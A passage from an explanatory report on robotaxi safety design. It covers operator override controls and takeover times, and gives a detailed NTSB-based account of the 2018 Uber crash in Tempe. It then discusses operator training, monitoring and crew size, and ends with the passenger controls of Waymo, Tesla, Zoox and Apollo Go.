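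Robotaxis with a trained operator at the wheel should avoid this half-released state. The simplest rule is that any deliberate use of the wheel, brake or accelerator ends automatic steering and speed control together, with a distinctive tone. But touching the brake on a bend then also ends automatic steering, so operators have to keep their hands on or very near the wheel. If a company lets operators keep their hands away from the wheel, it needs a different rule that keeps automatic steering on until someone takes the wheel.

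Brake thresholds can be lower than steering thresholds, because an operator has little reason to touch the brake except to slow the car. Researchers commonly count a movement of 2 degrees at the wheel or 10% at the brake pedal as a driver's first conscious input, according to Liang and colleagues. Those figures are conventions for measuring reactions, and nobody has shown that they are the best thresholds for releasing control. They are still a useful comparison, because a car that requires much more movement will ignore some deliberate inputs. The company should test its settings on rough roads and with its weakest operators before using them in traffic.

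### Which command wins

The system and the operator will sometimes give opposite commands, so the company has to decide in advance which takes precedence. The rule should be the same in every car, since an operator who changes cars between shifts has no time to remember the differences.

| Conflict | Command that should win | Main risk of this rule |
|---|---|---|
| The operator brakes while the system accelerates | The operator's brake | A foot resting on the pedal slows the car |
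| The operator and the system steer in different directions | The operator's steering | A knock on the wheel releases control by accident |
| The operator accelerates while the system brakes | Usually the operator's accelerator | The operator meant to press the brake |
| The operator presses both pedals | The brake | The car stops where it needed to keep moving |
| A remote assistant sends a path while the operator is driving | The operator's driving | The assistant thinks the car is following the path |

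The accelerator is the hardest case. NHTSA investigated complaints that Teslas braked for no visible reason, typically slowing by 10 to 20 miles an hour over one to three seconds at highway speed. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking. Without that option, they would have had to wait while the traffic behind caught up.

People sometimes press the wrong pedal or misremember which one they pressed. In the experiment in *What Happens When Autonomous Vehicle Technology Fails?*, more than three-quarters of drivers accelerated and steered after taking over, and a third of those thought they had braked. One possible compromise is to let a light press of the accelerator cancel ordinary braking but require a firm press to cancel emergency braking for an obstacle. This won't help someone who stamps on the accelerator by mistake. Training makes that mistake less likely for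 safety operators, so their accelerator should still override automatic braking.

### When the driving computer has failed

A computer that keeps sending wrong commands is worse than one that goes dead. The software that should detect the operator's foot on the brake and switch itself off may have frozen. *Other Autonomous Vehicle Safety Argument Observations* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) describes a design with this flaw, in which the "big red button" for disengaging the system is just another input to the main driving computer. If that computer fails, the button may do nothing. An on-screen command, like the one a Tesla operator used to stop for a reversing UPS truck, also depends on the screen and its software.

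A sounder design puts a small, simple controller between the driving computer and the steering and brake motors. The controller has its own power supply and its own wires to the pedals, the steering sensor and the stop button. When the operator acts, it blocks the computer's commands, whatever the computer is doing. It also blocks them and sounds an alarm if the computer stops sending its regular signal that it is running. The steering wheel and brake pedal should keep their mechanical connections so the operator can still steer and brake if the electronics fail.

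Designers also have to decide how the stop button stops the car. Motional (2021) describes the red button in its driverless vehicles as a switch or other control for emergency shutoff, but a button that only shuts off the computer may leave the car rolling until someone brakes. If the computer has to carry out the stop, the button won't work when the computer has failed. The separate controller can apply the brakes itself, although it has no view of the road and cannot steer around anything. This crude stop is a reasonable last resort, but the brake pedal is a better way to stop a car that has an operator at the wheel.

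ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for preventing harm from electrical and electronic malfunctions, provides a method for deciding how reliable these controls must be. Engineers list what could malfunction and rate each hazard by how badly it could hurt someone, how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction would matter, and how easily the people involved could avoid the harm. The ratings together determine an integrity level from A to D, with D the most demanding. Higher levels require more rigorous design and testing, and hardware that detects more of its own faults.

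In a test car, the safety operator is usually the person who avoids the harm. If the override fails, engineers can no longer assume that the operator will avoid harm from the other hazards on the list. Losing the ability to override in traffic would therefore probably get a rating at or near D. The standard also requires engineers to show that less reliable parts cannot interfere with more reliable ones, which rules out running the override as one more program on an experimental driving computer. It also covers hidden faults, such as a broken wire behind a stop button. Nobody would notice the fault until they needed the button, so operators should test it before each shift.

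*On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) notes that the standard was originally written for systems in cars that people drive, such as airbags and stability control. Applying it in full to driving software that changes every few weeks would be very hard. *SAE J3018 for operational safety* (2024), a post on Koopman's blog, argues that during testing, the red button and takeover functions need to conform to ISO 26262 but the entire vehicle does not. This makes sense because the override hardware can stay the same while the driving software changes.

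ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, however, so conforming to it does not prevent poor design choices, such as a torque threshold that is too high for a small operator. A company also needs track tests in which engineers freeze the computer, cut its power or make it command a sharp turn, and operators have to take over without knowing which to expect.

### Showing who is driving

An operator who wrongly thinks the system is driving may leave the car to drift, and one who wrongly thinks they have taken over may find the wheel resisting them. Hua, Antona-Makoshi and Neurauter (2025), in *Status and Challenges of Level 3 Automated Driving Systems*, list confusion about who has control among the causes of misuse. They describe the turquoise lights that Mercedes-Benz and BMW put on the steering wheel, with matching lights on the outside of the car, to show that the system is driving.

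A light on the wheel is a good choice because it is close to the operator's hands and near their view of the road. It should go out only when the system has released the steering and brakes, so the signal should come from the separate controller, which can detect whose commands are reaching the motors. A display that gets its information from the driving computer may keep showing "manual" while a faulty computer is still steering.

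The operator also needs different sounds for a request and for a completed release. If both used the same chime, an operator who had just taken over could mistake the confirmation for another request. If a request goes unanswered, the sound should get louder and the car should begin to slow, because the operator may be ill or asleep.

### Steadying the car and handing back control

The danger often grows briefly after the operator takes over. Wang and Zhou examined 2,031 takeovers in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system released control. They calculated the time to collision, meaning how long the car would take to hit the one ahead if neither changed speed. In 78.5% of cases, the time to collision fell lower in the five seconds after release than at any point in the five seconds before. In takeovers with braking, the average time to collision was lowest about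 1.2 seconds after release.

This means the system should not withdraw all assistance at once. Automatic emergency braking and stability control can stay on after the driving system hands over control, and brake support can add force if the operator presses too gently. The finding does not show that taking over made things worse, because brakes need time to slow a car and drivers tend to take over when a situation is already deteriorating.

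Returning to manual driving may itself be difficult. *Automation Aftereffects*, by Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, notes that drivers in simulator studies responded later and made more aggressive avoidance manoeuvres after a period of automation. An operator who has just swerved may need some time on a straight, quiet street before doing anything else.

The system should resume driving only when the operator deliberately tells it to. If it resumes whenever the operator lets go of the wheel, it may steer straight back towards a cyclist the operator has just avoided, because its plan has not changed. In the simulator study *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), participants handed control back after they had steadied the car in the right-hand lane and thought it was safe. Before resuming, a robotaxi can also check that it is in its lane and inside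 its operational design domain, that no fault is active, and that nobody is pressing a pedal.

A minimum delay before automated mode can be re-engaged also helps, though there is no established figure. In Wang and Zhou's closing cases, the conflict took a median of about 2.1 seconds to resolve, and roughly a quarter had not resolved after 5 seconds. Ten seconds would therefore be a cautious starting point for testing. If the takeover followed a sensor or computer fault, automated mode should stay unavailable until somebody has dealt with the cause, however long that takes.

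### How long takeovers take

Zhang and colleagues collected 520 average takeover times from studies with a total of 4,556 participants. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. The participants were ordinary drivers rather than trained operators, and nearly all were in simulators. Many were doing something else when they had to respond. Holding a device such as a phone added 1.33 seconds, and drivers who had already done one takeover in the same experiment responded about a second faster.

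The mean was 2.25 seconds in highly urgent situations and 2.14 seconds at Level 2, where the driver is supposed to be watching the road. These conditions are closer to a safety operator's job, so 2.7 seconds is probably too long for an attentive operator facing an obvious danger, though it is reasonable for one whose attention has wandered.

Times in California's early test reports were much shorter. Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, analysed reports for September 2014 to November 2015, when companies had to state how quickly their test drivers took control. Google's drivers averaged 0.83 seconds in 165 system failures, and Mercedes-Benz's drivers averaged 0.84 seconds in 487. Google said its drivers had rigorous formal training. They were driving on real roads and had been told to take control as often as they felt necessary.

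However, the state's definition started the clock when the car alerted the driver, so these times leave out how long a person takes to notice a problem unaided and cannot be applied to silent failures. The companies also took the measurements themselves, and several reported only upper limits such as "less than one second". Times varied more in a larger set of 1,143 cases from four manufacturers. Liang and colleagues report company averages from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds and calculate an overall mean of 1.14 seconds. *Automated Vehicle Disengagement Reaction Time Compared to Human Brake Reaction Time* (2019) notes that only early versions of the report required reaction times, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether today's operators are as quick.

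Besides their training, the two groups differed in what they were doing, how their takeovers began and whether they were in a real car, so the gap between 0.8 and 2.7 seconds doesn't isolate the effect of training.

Newer studies have looked more closely at what counts as taking over. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) separately measures how long drivers take to look back at the road, press the mode button and consciously take control. A driver could press the button promptly and still not know what is happening outside. Wang and Zhou's 2026 recordings come from real roads, but most driver-initiated takeovers have no request to measure from, so they give no comparable takeover time. Users of openpilot, an open-source driving system, contributed many of the recordings, so enthusiasts are probably overrepresented.

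Regulators allow more time for takeover in cars whose drivers may look away. Hua and colleagues report that the United Nations rules for Level 3 lane-keeping systems require at least 10 seconds for the transition. They also say there is no universally accepted safe takeover time. A safety operator in a robotaxi may have only a second or two, so the job requires continuous attention.

### Turning seconds into metres

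The distance a car needs to stop has two parts. It first travels at full speed until the operator brakes, and then it slows down:

distance = speed × takeover time + speed² / (2 × braking)

Speed is in metres per second and braking in metres per second squared. Hard braking on a dry road is about 7 m/s². If the operator takes 0.8 seconds to start braking, a car at 40 km/h (11.1 m/s) travels about 9 metres in that time and 9 more before it stops. The last column of the table uses gentler braking of 3.3 m/s², the median peak deceleration in Wang and Zhou's cases of rapid closing.

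| Speed | 0.8 s, braking at 7 m/s² | 2.7 s, braking at 7 m/s² | 0.8 s, braking at 3.3 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 km/h (25 mph) | 18 m | 39 m | 28 m |
| 105 km/h (65 mph) | 84 m | 140 m | 152 m |

Suppose a car travelling at 40 km/h needs to brake for a pedestrian standing 30 metres ahead. The quicker operator stops it about 12 metres short. The slower operator doesn't touch the brake before the car has covered all 30 metres, so it hits the pedestrian at 40 km/h.

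On a highway, how hard the operator brakes matters even more. An operator who reacts in 0.8 seconds but brakes gently needs more room to stop than one who takes 2.7 seconds and brakes hard. The drivers behind the 3.3 figure may not have needed to brake harder, so it does not show how hard they could brake. Still, the result is a good reason to have operators practise full braking and to provide brake support that helps them reach it.

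The budget has to allow for slow responses, not just average ones. The standard deviation in Google's reports was 0.53 seconds, so a response two standard deviations slower than the mean takes about 1.9 seconds. At 40 km/h, that raises the stopping distance from 18 metres to 30. Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, say that a safety case for road testing has to account for the failures a company expects and how well supervisors can actually handle them. This requires estimating how far away an operator will recognise each kind of failure, then keeping the test speed low enough that even a slow response comes in time. If the system might swerve into a car two metres away in the next lane, no operator can take over quickly enough, so engineers have to prevent that failure another way.

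### When stopping in the lane is wrong

The stopping formula doesn't account for the vehicle behind. Suppose a car follows a robotaxi two seconds back, and its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 5 m/s². If the robotaxi brakes at 7 m/s² from 40 km/h, the car stops about 2 metres short of it. From 105 km/h, the car needs nearly 10 metres more than it has, so it hits the robotaxi. Hard braking is still right if a person is in the road, but for a doubtful sensor reading on a clear highway, it is better to slow gradually and move to the shoulder.

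A stop can also do harm without a crash. Koopman and Widen (2024) discuss reports of robotaxis in San Francisco that interfered with emergency crews, which a car can do just by stopping. Stopping on a railway crossing or beside a burning building is also dangerous. In these places the operator needs to keep the car moving, at least for a short distance.

A stop command that always means "brake here" is too simple, but an operator in trouble has no time to choose from a menu. If the car is moving slowly, the command could stop it in its lane, and if it is moving fast, the command could take it to the nearest safe place. The brake pedal would always be available for an immediate stop. A trained operator can be expected to understand the difference, but a passenger pressing a stop button can't.

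Pulling over requires the system to see and steer, so if its detection or planning has failed, the manoeuvre may be more dangerous than stopping in place. An operator at the wheel should then take over and drive the car to the shoulder. Without an operator, the car can only stop blind or attempt a manoeuvre it may not be able to perform, so a company planning to remove its operators needs backup sensors and a second computer good enough to get the car to the side of the road.

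## Selecting, training and monitoring operators

Operators find it hard to keep watching a car that rarely fails, and harder as the car improves. A company therefore has to plan for even its best operators to become less attentive.

### How attention fades

People get worse at detecting targets during a long watch, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement. *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment*, a study of air traffic controllers, cites an experiment in which people's detection of targets fell by 15% within 30 minutes of a monotonous task. The participants weren't driving, so the figure mainly shows how soon the decline can begin. *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue* lists conditions that bring it on, including a long time on one task, too little to do, and rare critical events, all of which an operator in a reliable car faces.

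Research on driving points the same way. McWilliams and Ward (2021), in *Underload on the Road*, describe how supervising a partly automated car on a monotonous highway leaves drivers with little to do and less able to respond to threats. *Fatigue and mental underload further pronounced in L3 conditionally automated driving* (2024) recorded drivers' brain activity on a test track and found more fatigue and underload at Level 3, where the driver has even less to do. *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021) reviews several studies in which drivers looked away from the road and took up other activities once automation was on. They were less distracted when traffic or visibility got worse, so an operator's mind may wander most on a quiet, familiar street. But people can supervise well, at least for the length of an experiment. The review also cites evidence that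 people who have instructions or a motive to watch the traffic understand it better under automation, because they don't have to drive at the same time.

Operators get worse at detecting failures as failures become rarer, which is the hardest part of monitoring for a robotaxi company. The NTSB reviewed this research in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) and concluded that a better system makes its operator more likely to become complacent and miss a failure.

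Suppose, using invented numbers, that a car makes a dangerous mistake once every 100 hours and its operator misses 1 in 50 of them. That leaves one uncorrected mistake every 5,000 hours. Engineers then improve the software so that it makes a dangerous mistake only once every 1,000 hours, but the operator gets bored and now misses 1 in 5. There is still one uncorrected mistake every 5,000 hours, so the test is no safer.

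### The crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, at 9:58 p.m., an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona, outside a crosswalk. The car, a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own driving system, had been driving itself for about 19 minutes with one operator at the wheel. The road was dry and the street lights were working. The NTSB reconstructed the last six seconds before the crash from the car's data and video.

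| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | No detection yet | Looks down towards the bottom of the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg; the system classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Lidar detects an unknown object; the system assumes it will stay still | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "unknown", and between standing still and travelling in the next lane | Looking down |
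| 2.6 | Changes to "bicycle", soon predicting travel in the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Changes to "unknown", partly in the car's path; plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Changes to "bicycle", fully in the car's path; begins a one-second delay | Looking down |
| 1 | Delay continues | Looks up at about this time |
| 0.2 | Delay ends; sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
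| 0.02 | Gives up control | Starts to steer left |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

The sensors detected Herzberg early enough, but the software never correctly identified her or predicted her path. Each time it changed its classification, it discarded the record of her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It also made no allowance for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk, although Uber used motorised dummies to train its operators for this hazard. The operators said they met such pedestrians routinely.

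Uber had added the one-second delay, which it called action suppression, because false alarms could make the car brake violently when it didn't need to. The delay applied when avoiding a crash would take unusually hard or abrupt braking. It was meant to give the software time to check the hazard, or the operator time to take over, but the car did not alert the operator when the delay began. After the delay, the system would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if that would prevent the crash completely. It would not brake hard just to make a crash less severe.

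When the one-second delay began, the car was doing 43 mph and Herzberg was about 22 metres ahead. At the hardest braking that police judged possible on that road, the car needed about 21 metres to stop. Brakes take a moment to reach full force, so without the delay the car might still have hit her, but at a much lower speed.

Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking might also have helped, but Uber's design switched them off whenever its own system was driving. The two sets of radar used the same frequencies, and there was no rule for which system's brake commands took priority. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Emergency braking prevented the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation came from the manufacturer and assumed perfect sensors, but independent track tests also found that a standard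 XC90 could avoid a test dummy or slow down substantially. After the crash, Uber resolved these conflicts between the two systems by changing its radar frequencies and setting priorities for brake commands.

### The operator and the company

Video from inside the car showed that the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, looked down at the console for nearly 11 of the 31.5 minutes the car was moving, or 34% of the time. Her longest glance lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road during the previous lap. In the last three minutes she glanced down 23 times, seven of them for at least three seconds. Phone records showed that a television programme was streaming throughout the trip.

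The problem was that Vasquez missed a failure that came without a warning, not that she reacted slowly. She began to steer about a second after looking up, close to the times companies reported for their trained test drivers in California. About 19 minutes before the crash, she had also taken over within three seconds when the car prompted her to.

The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver coming out of the bend before the crash site could have stopped in time by braking fully within 1.9 seconds. This limit looks too strict, because the investigators seem to have subtracted the car's 2.1-second stopping time from the time left before impact, although a car covers less ground while braking. The stopping formula gives about 2.6 seconds, which strengthens their conclusion that an attentive operator could probably have prevented the crash.

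The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It found that Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and a lack of measures against complacency. It also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing as contributing factors.

Uber could have found the problem earlier, because it had cameras pointing at its operators. Its managers rarely watched the recordings, usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Even so, they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rules between April 2017 and February 2018. The Tempe centre employed 254 operators at the time of the crash. Uber's policy was to dismiss anyone who used a phone while operating a car, but it dismissed only nine of the 18 and retrained the others. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's videos.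 She had received a performance award for late 2017 based on professionalism, collaboration and initiative, none of which measures whether an operator is looking at the road.

Uber had no safety department, no formal safety plan and no full policy on fatigue. In autumn 2017 it had also cut the operators in each car from two to one. Until then, a second operator in the passenger seat had logged unusual events on a laptop. Uber replaced the laptop with a simpler tablet and gave both jobs to the operator at the wheel, which let it run more cars. That operator now had to look away from the road occasionally to use the tablet, with nobody beside them to notice if their eyes wandered.

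### The criminal case

Prosecutors declined to charge Uber but charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020 (Shepardson, Reuters). Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment on 28 July 2023 (Newsday, 2023), and the judge imposed three years of supervised probation. LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* reports that the offence could become a misdemeanour if Vasquez completed probation.

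The authorities said Vasquez was looking down while streaming the show. Her lawyers said the show was playing on a personal phone on the passenger seat, and that she was looking at a messaging program for Uber employees on a work phone. They also argued that a crash was bound to happen eventually once Uber had taken the second employee out of the car. In either case, a company designing a test programme should ban personal phones in the car and should not send work messages to someone who is supposed to be watching the road.

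### Standards and hiring

The main industry standard for this job is SAE J3018, SAE International's *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing of Prototype Automated Driving System (ADS)-Operated Vehicles* (2020). It covers how to train test drivers who sit in the car and run road tests with them. It leaves out remote test drivers because too little was known about remote testing. Koopman's post *SAE J3018 for operational safety* recommends the standard as a minimum but criticises it for assuming that trained drivers will be effective instead of requiring companies to measure whether they are.

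The full standard costs money, but the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, publishes a free, voluntary best practice on the same subject, AVSC (2019). In California, companies must follow the rules in California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*.

| Check before hiring | AVSC | California |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | At least three years' driving experience | A valid licence for the past three years |
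| Driving record | No serious violations in three years | No more than one point for listed violations, and no at-fault crash that injured or killed someone |
| Alcohol and drugs | A drug test | No conviction or licence suspension for driving under the influence in ten years |
| Criminal record | No felony in at least three years | No separate rule for test drivers |
| Attitude | Interviews and questionnaires | No rule |

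Record checks keep out dangerous drivers but do little to identify people who can keep watching a car that behaves well. Uber had similar checks, and the NTSB ruled out Vasquez's licence, experience and knowledge of the system as factors in the crash. AVSC's interviews are more relevant because they are meant to find people who are interested in new technology without trusting it naively, and who expect the car to fail even after many successful trips.

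Better still, a company could test candidates directly by having each one supervise a simulated car for two hours, with only one or two silent faults, and recording where they look and when they take over. *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026) notes that attention varies greatly between people. But one good session is weak evidence, because Mole and colleagues found that response times varied more within the same person than between people.

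### Training with planned faults

AVSC recommends building up the training in steps, with tests that trainees must pass before they go on.

1. In the classroom, trainees learn traffic law, what each sensor does well and badly, what the system cannot yet handle, and how to tell whether it is engaged.
2. On a closed course, they drive by hand first, practising hard braking, evasive manoeuvres and regaining control afterwards.
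3. They then supervise the system in staged scenes where the instructors know what it will do.
4. Instructors introduce faults that require a takeover, such as a degraded sensor or a situation beyond the system's abilities. They can use a simulator for the most dangerous ones.
5. After a written test and a closed-course test, trainees go onto public roads, at first as an observer or co-driver and then at the wheel under supervision, in steadily harder traffic.

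AVSC rightly says that instructors should never inject faults on public roads, because other people there have not agreed to take part. This makes closed-course practice more valuable, since real faults on the road are too rare to learn from. Suppose a car needs an urgent takeover once every 40 hours and an operator supervises it for 20 hours a week. The operator then gets one real chance to practise every two weeks, so a morning on the track with 20 faults provides as much practice as 40 weeks on the road.

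A training morning with 20 faults teaches people to expect one every few minutes. Trainees also need sessions in which the car drives perfectly for an hour or more before a single fault, which is much closer to the job. Afterwards, instructors can show trainees the video of their own eyes. AVSC similarly recommends random attention checks during training, so that operators learn to notice when their minds have drifted.

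The California DMV requires behind-the-wheel instruction from an experienced driver, defensive driving training that includes practice in recovering from hazardous situations, and training that matches the operator's experience with the technology to the system's maturity. The rule doesn't explain how to match them. One sensible reading is that experienced operators should be assigned to early versions, which fail often and in strange ways. Beginners may be assigned to a mature version, but they will see very few failures to learn from, so they need more planned faults on the track.

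Neither California nor AVSC sets a minimum number of supervised road hours. After the crash, Uber's new programme required at least 30 hours of instruction and evaluation before anyone operated a test car. Hours alone are weak evidence of readiness, since Vasquez had completed three weeks of training and driven the route 73 times in automated mode before the crash. A company should also require each trainee to handle a set number of unannounced faults correctly on the track, and to complete several supervised shifts without long glances away from the road.

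### Shift limits

AVSC suggests a 15-minute break after every two hours of supervising as a baseline, with more breaks on complex streets or for tired operators. It found no definitive research on shift length and points to federal limits for other jobs, such as 10 hours of driving for bus drivers. Those limits are a poor guide because operators, unlike bus drivers, are not busy steering. Before the crash, Uber allowed up to 10 hours of driving. When it resumed testing in December 2018, it limited each person to four hours in the driver's seat per shift, with a mandatory break after two hours.

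Four hours is a better starting point, though even two hours without a break is long if attention can fall within 30 minutes. A crew of two can swap seats every hour if both are qualified to drive. California limits working hours for test drivers of heavy lorries, but its test-driver rules set no limits for ordinary robotaxis.

Shift limits would not have prevented the Tempe crash. Vasquez had been driving for only about 45 minutes, and investigators found no evidence of fatigue.

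### Monitoring the operator's eyes

A camera facing the operator can track where they look, how their head moves and how often they blink. AVSC recommends real-time warnings, or regular reviews of the recordings if the system cannot give them. It also recommends a mature monitoring system, since a company shouldn't be testing two unproven systems in the same car.

The Tempe recordings show that a simple alarm might have prevented the crash. An alarm that sounded whenever the operator looked down for three seconds would have gone off about seven times in the last three minutes, the final time three seconds before impact. If the operator had then braked fully within about a second and a half, the car would have stopped before reaching Herzberg. A supervisor who received the earlier alarms could also have ended the shift during the first lap. After the crash, Uber installed a camera that sounded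 a chime when the operator looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor, who reviewed the video.

A gaze camera can miss inattention, because people can look at the road while thinking about something else. *Classification of Safety Driver Attention During Autonomous Vehicle Operation* (2023) describes a system that measures attention by combining data about the driver with data from the vehicle. That may catch more, although the car's movement is weak evidence of attention when the operator isn't steering. Testing whether operators notice hazards and faults is more convincing. A company could compare the hazards an operator mentions after a trip with those on the recording, and it should also track how quickly each operator responds to planned faults.

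### Refresher tests and removal from duty

AVSC recommends regular tests of driving skill and knowledge of the current software, and refresher sessions that repeat the evasive manoeuvres and planned faults. It also recommends a briefing at least once a day on recent changes and known weaknesses. The briefings matter because an update can make an operator's experience misleading. For example, a car that used to stop well for cyclists may stop less well after a change meant to improve something else.

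AVSC doesn't say how often to repeat the full tests. Operators get less practice as failures become rarer, so the interval should get shorter as the system improves. A company could start by repeating them every three months, and require a session before anyone returns from a long absence.

The California DMV requires companies to enrol test drivers in a state scheme that monitors their driving records, and to remove at once anyone who no longer qualifies. But an operator who watches videos in a test car without crashing or getting a ticket still has a clean record, so the company needs its own rules on distraction. It should immediately remove anyone who uses a phone at the wheel, without the exceptions Uber made. A pattern of long glances away from the road should end the operator's shift and lead to retraining, and a second pattern should end the assignment.

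Operators should be able to report tiredness without penalty. If they lose pay for saying they are too tired to continue, they will stop saying it. A month before the crash, Uber told supervisors that tired operators could go home without being disciplined. This was a good policy, but it was little more than a memo.

### One operator or two

A second operator can help watch the road, take over the note-taking, and tell the first to look up. GM's subsidiary Cruise still used two operators when Uber had cut back to one (Fortune, 2019). The NTSB concluded that removing the second operator had taken away a layer of protection, and Uber went back to two after the crash.

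Adding a second person helps less than it would if the two people's lapses were unrelated. If each missed one hazard in ten independently, both would miss only one in a hundred. In practice, their lapses often coincide because both get bored on the same empty road, they may distract each other by talking, and each may relax because the other is there. The second person also usually has no pedals, so they have to shout a warning that the driver must then understand and act on, which may take too long when a pedestrian is a second away. The second person probably does more good by keeping the driver attentive all day than by spotting hazards at the last moment.

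The cost is much clearer: in a round-the-clock service, a second operator means about 4.2 more workers per car.

AVSC recommends at least two people during early testing, so that the driver can concentrate on safety. A second person helps most with note-taking at this stage, when the system does many odd things. But the operator's attention is likely to be worst later, when the system rarely fails and the company will want to save the second salary. Mature software is therefore not enough to justify going down to one person.

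A company should keep two people in each car until the car can record events without the driver's help and a gaze alarm, backed by live supervision, has worked reliably for some months. It should then test single operators and two-person crews on faults staged on a track, and keep the second person if single operators miss more of the faults. Uber instead removed the second person when hardly anyone was watching the videos of its operators.

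### Pressure to intervene less

Operators who watch the road closely can also take over too late because they think the company wants fewer takeovers. The pressure may come from a target for miles per disengagement, from engineers who want to see what the car will do, or from a manager who asks about every takeover that seemed unnecessary.

Uber instructed operators to intervene only when a collision was truly imminent, not merely because the system had made an error or misclassified something. Yet its software delayed emergency braking for one second, partly to give those same operators time to act. An attentive operator in Tempe who followed the instruction could have used up most of the time available for braking by waiting.

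Pressure to avoid takeovers should be visible in the recordings. Takeovers come later and with harder braking, and the mild, precautionary ones disappear. Operators may also move their feet away from the brake, or apologise in their notes for stepping in. A fall in takeovers after a software update may mean that the software has improved, but if the fall follows a meeting about targets, with the software and routes unchanged, the operators have probably changed their behaviour.

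The best counter-instruction is for operators to take over as soon as they are in doubt, with the assurance that they will never have to defend a takeover that turns out to be unnecessary. Google gave its early test drivers a similar instruction.

To encourage early takeovers, managers should also review late takeovers and missed hazards, leave the number of takeovers out of pay and performance ratings, and thank operators for stepping in early. It also helps if operators do not report to the people who need good test results. After the crash, Uber moved operator training and operational safety into a safety department independent of the teams developing and testing the software.

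## Controls for passengers and emergency crews

A robotaxi without a safety operator carries only passengers, who may have no driving licence and probably aren't watching the road. Companies give them a few ways to stop the car and call for help. Police and firefighters need other controls because they may have to keep an empty car still or move one out of an ambulance's way.

### What a passenger can do

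Waymo's *In-car features* lists a control that makes the car pull over and another that calls the company's support staff. Waymo also lets riders use the screens, seats and windows, but nothing else. Tesla's *Cybercab Rider Guide* (2026) and Zoox's *Rider Manual* (2025) describe similar controls in cars without a steering wheel. Details of the controls in Baidu's Apollo Go service in Wuhan, China, come from a passenger's account in FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), a report on the service's partial restart.

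| Service | Controls for stopping or getting help | What follows | Opening a door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Pull over and Support, on the screen or in the app | The car looks for a safe spot, and the rider can cancel | Pull the handle twice |
| Tesla Cybercab | Pull Over and Support on the screen, and a STOP button on the ceiling | The car pulls over, and staff may call | Touchscreen, or a full pull on the door lever in an emergency |
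| Zoox | Pull Over on the screen, and an Emergency Call Button on the ceiling | Staff confirm the request by voice, then the car pulls over | Touchscreen once parked, or an emergency handle |
| Apollo Go | SOS button on the ceiling | Staff answer by phone | Door button |

The Cybercab's STOP button sends a pull-over request, like the button on the touchscreen, rather than stopping the car immediately. To make the car stop in its lane, a passenger has to pull the door lever all the way up, which also opens the door. Tesla reserves this for immediate danger and warns that at highway speed the car may pull over instead.

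This is a poor arrangement, because a frightened passenger will expect STOP to stop the car and shouldn't have to open a door while it is moving to make that happen. Tesla's early Model Y service also kept the quicker command from riders. According to Not Tesla App's *How to Restart Your Tesla, Reboot or Reset Your Frozen Screen*, only the operator in the front seat had a "Stop in Lane" control. Tesla had reason to be careful, since an untrained person could use the control in fast traffic. But a separate button that works only on slow streets would be safer than the door lever.

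Zoox's voice check prevents accidental stops, but it takes time and depends on the network. The car could start looking for a place to stop while the call connects. Zoox also warns that its Emergency Call Button reaches Zoox, not 911, so passengers should dial 911 themselves in a life-threatening emergency.

Passengers may not know how to open the door. The Daily Dot reported that Waymo riders claimed they could not get out until they threatened to broadcast the incident. Waymo replied that they could have left at any time by pulling the handle twice, once to unlock the door and once to open it. Even if that is true, a passenger who doesn't know to pull the handle a second time can't get out.

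On 31 March 2026, at least 100 Apollo Go cars stopped in the road in Wuhan. Passengers could open the doors, but some were afraid to leave. 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese article written 100 days later, attributes the stoppage to a lost connection to Baidu's cloud computers, though FintecDaily reported in September that Baidu had still not published the cause. One passenger in FintecDaily's account waited ten minutes for staff who were due in five, then pressed the SOS button. Someone answered within 20 seconds and let the passenger leave. The door opened normally.

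Others had stopped on an elevated ring road. The Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026) reports that some were afraid to get out because traffic was passing on both sides. The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* cites local reports of people staying inside for nearly two hours. A working door and phone line were little use to them because the car had stopped in the middle of traffic. A draft Chinese national standard would require the driving system to handle a lost connection itself rather than leave it to remote assistants.

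### Why the wheel and pedals don't respond

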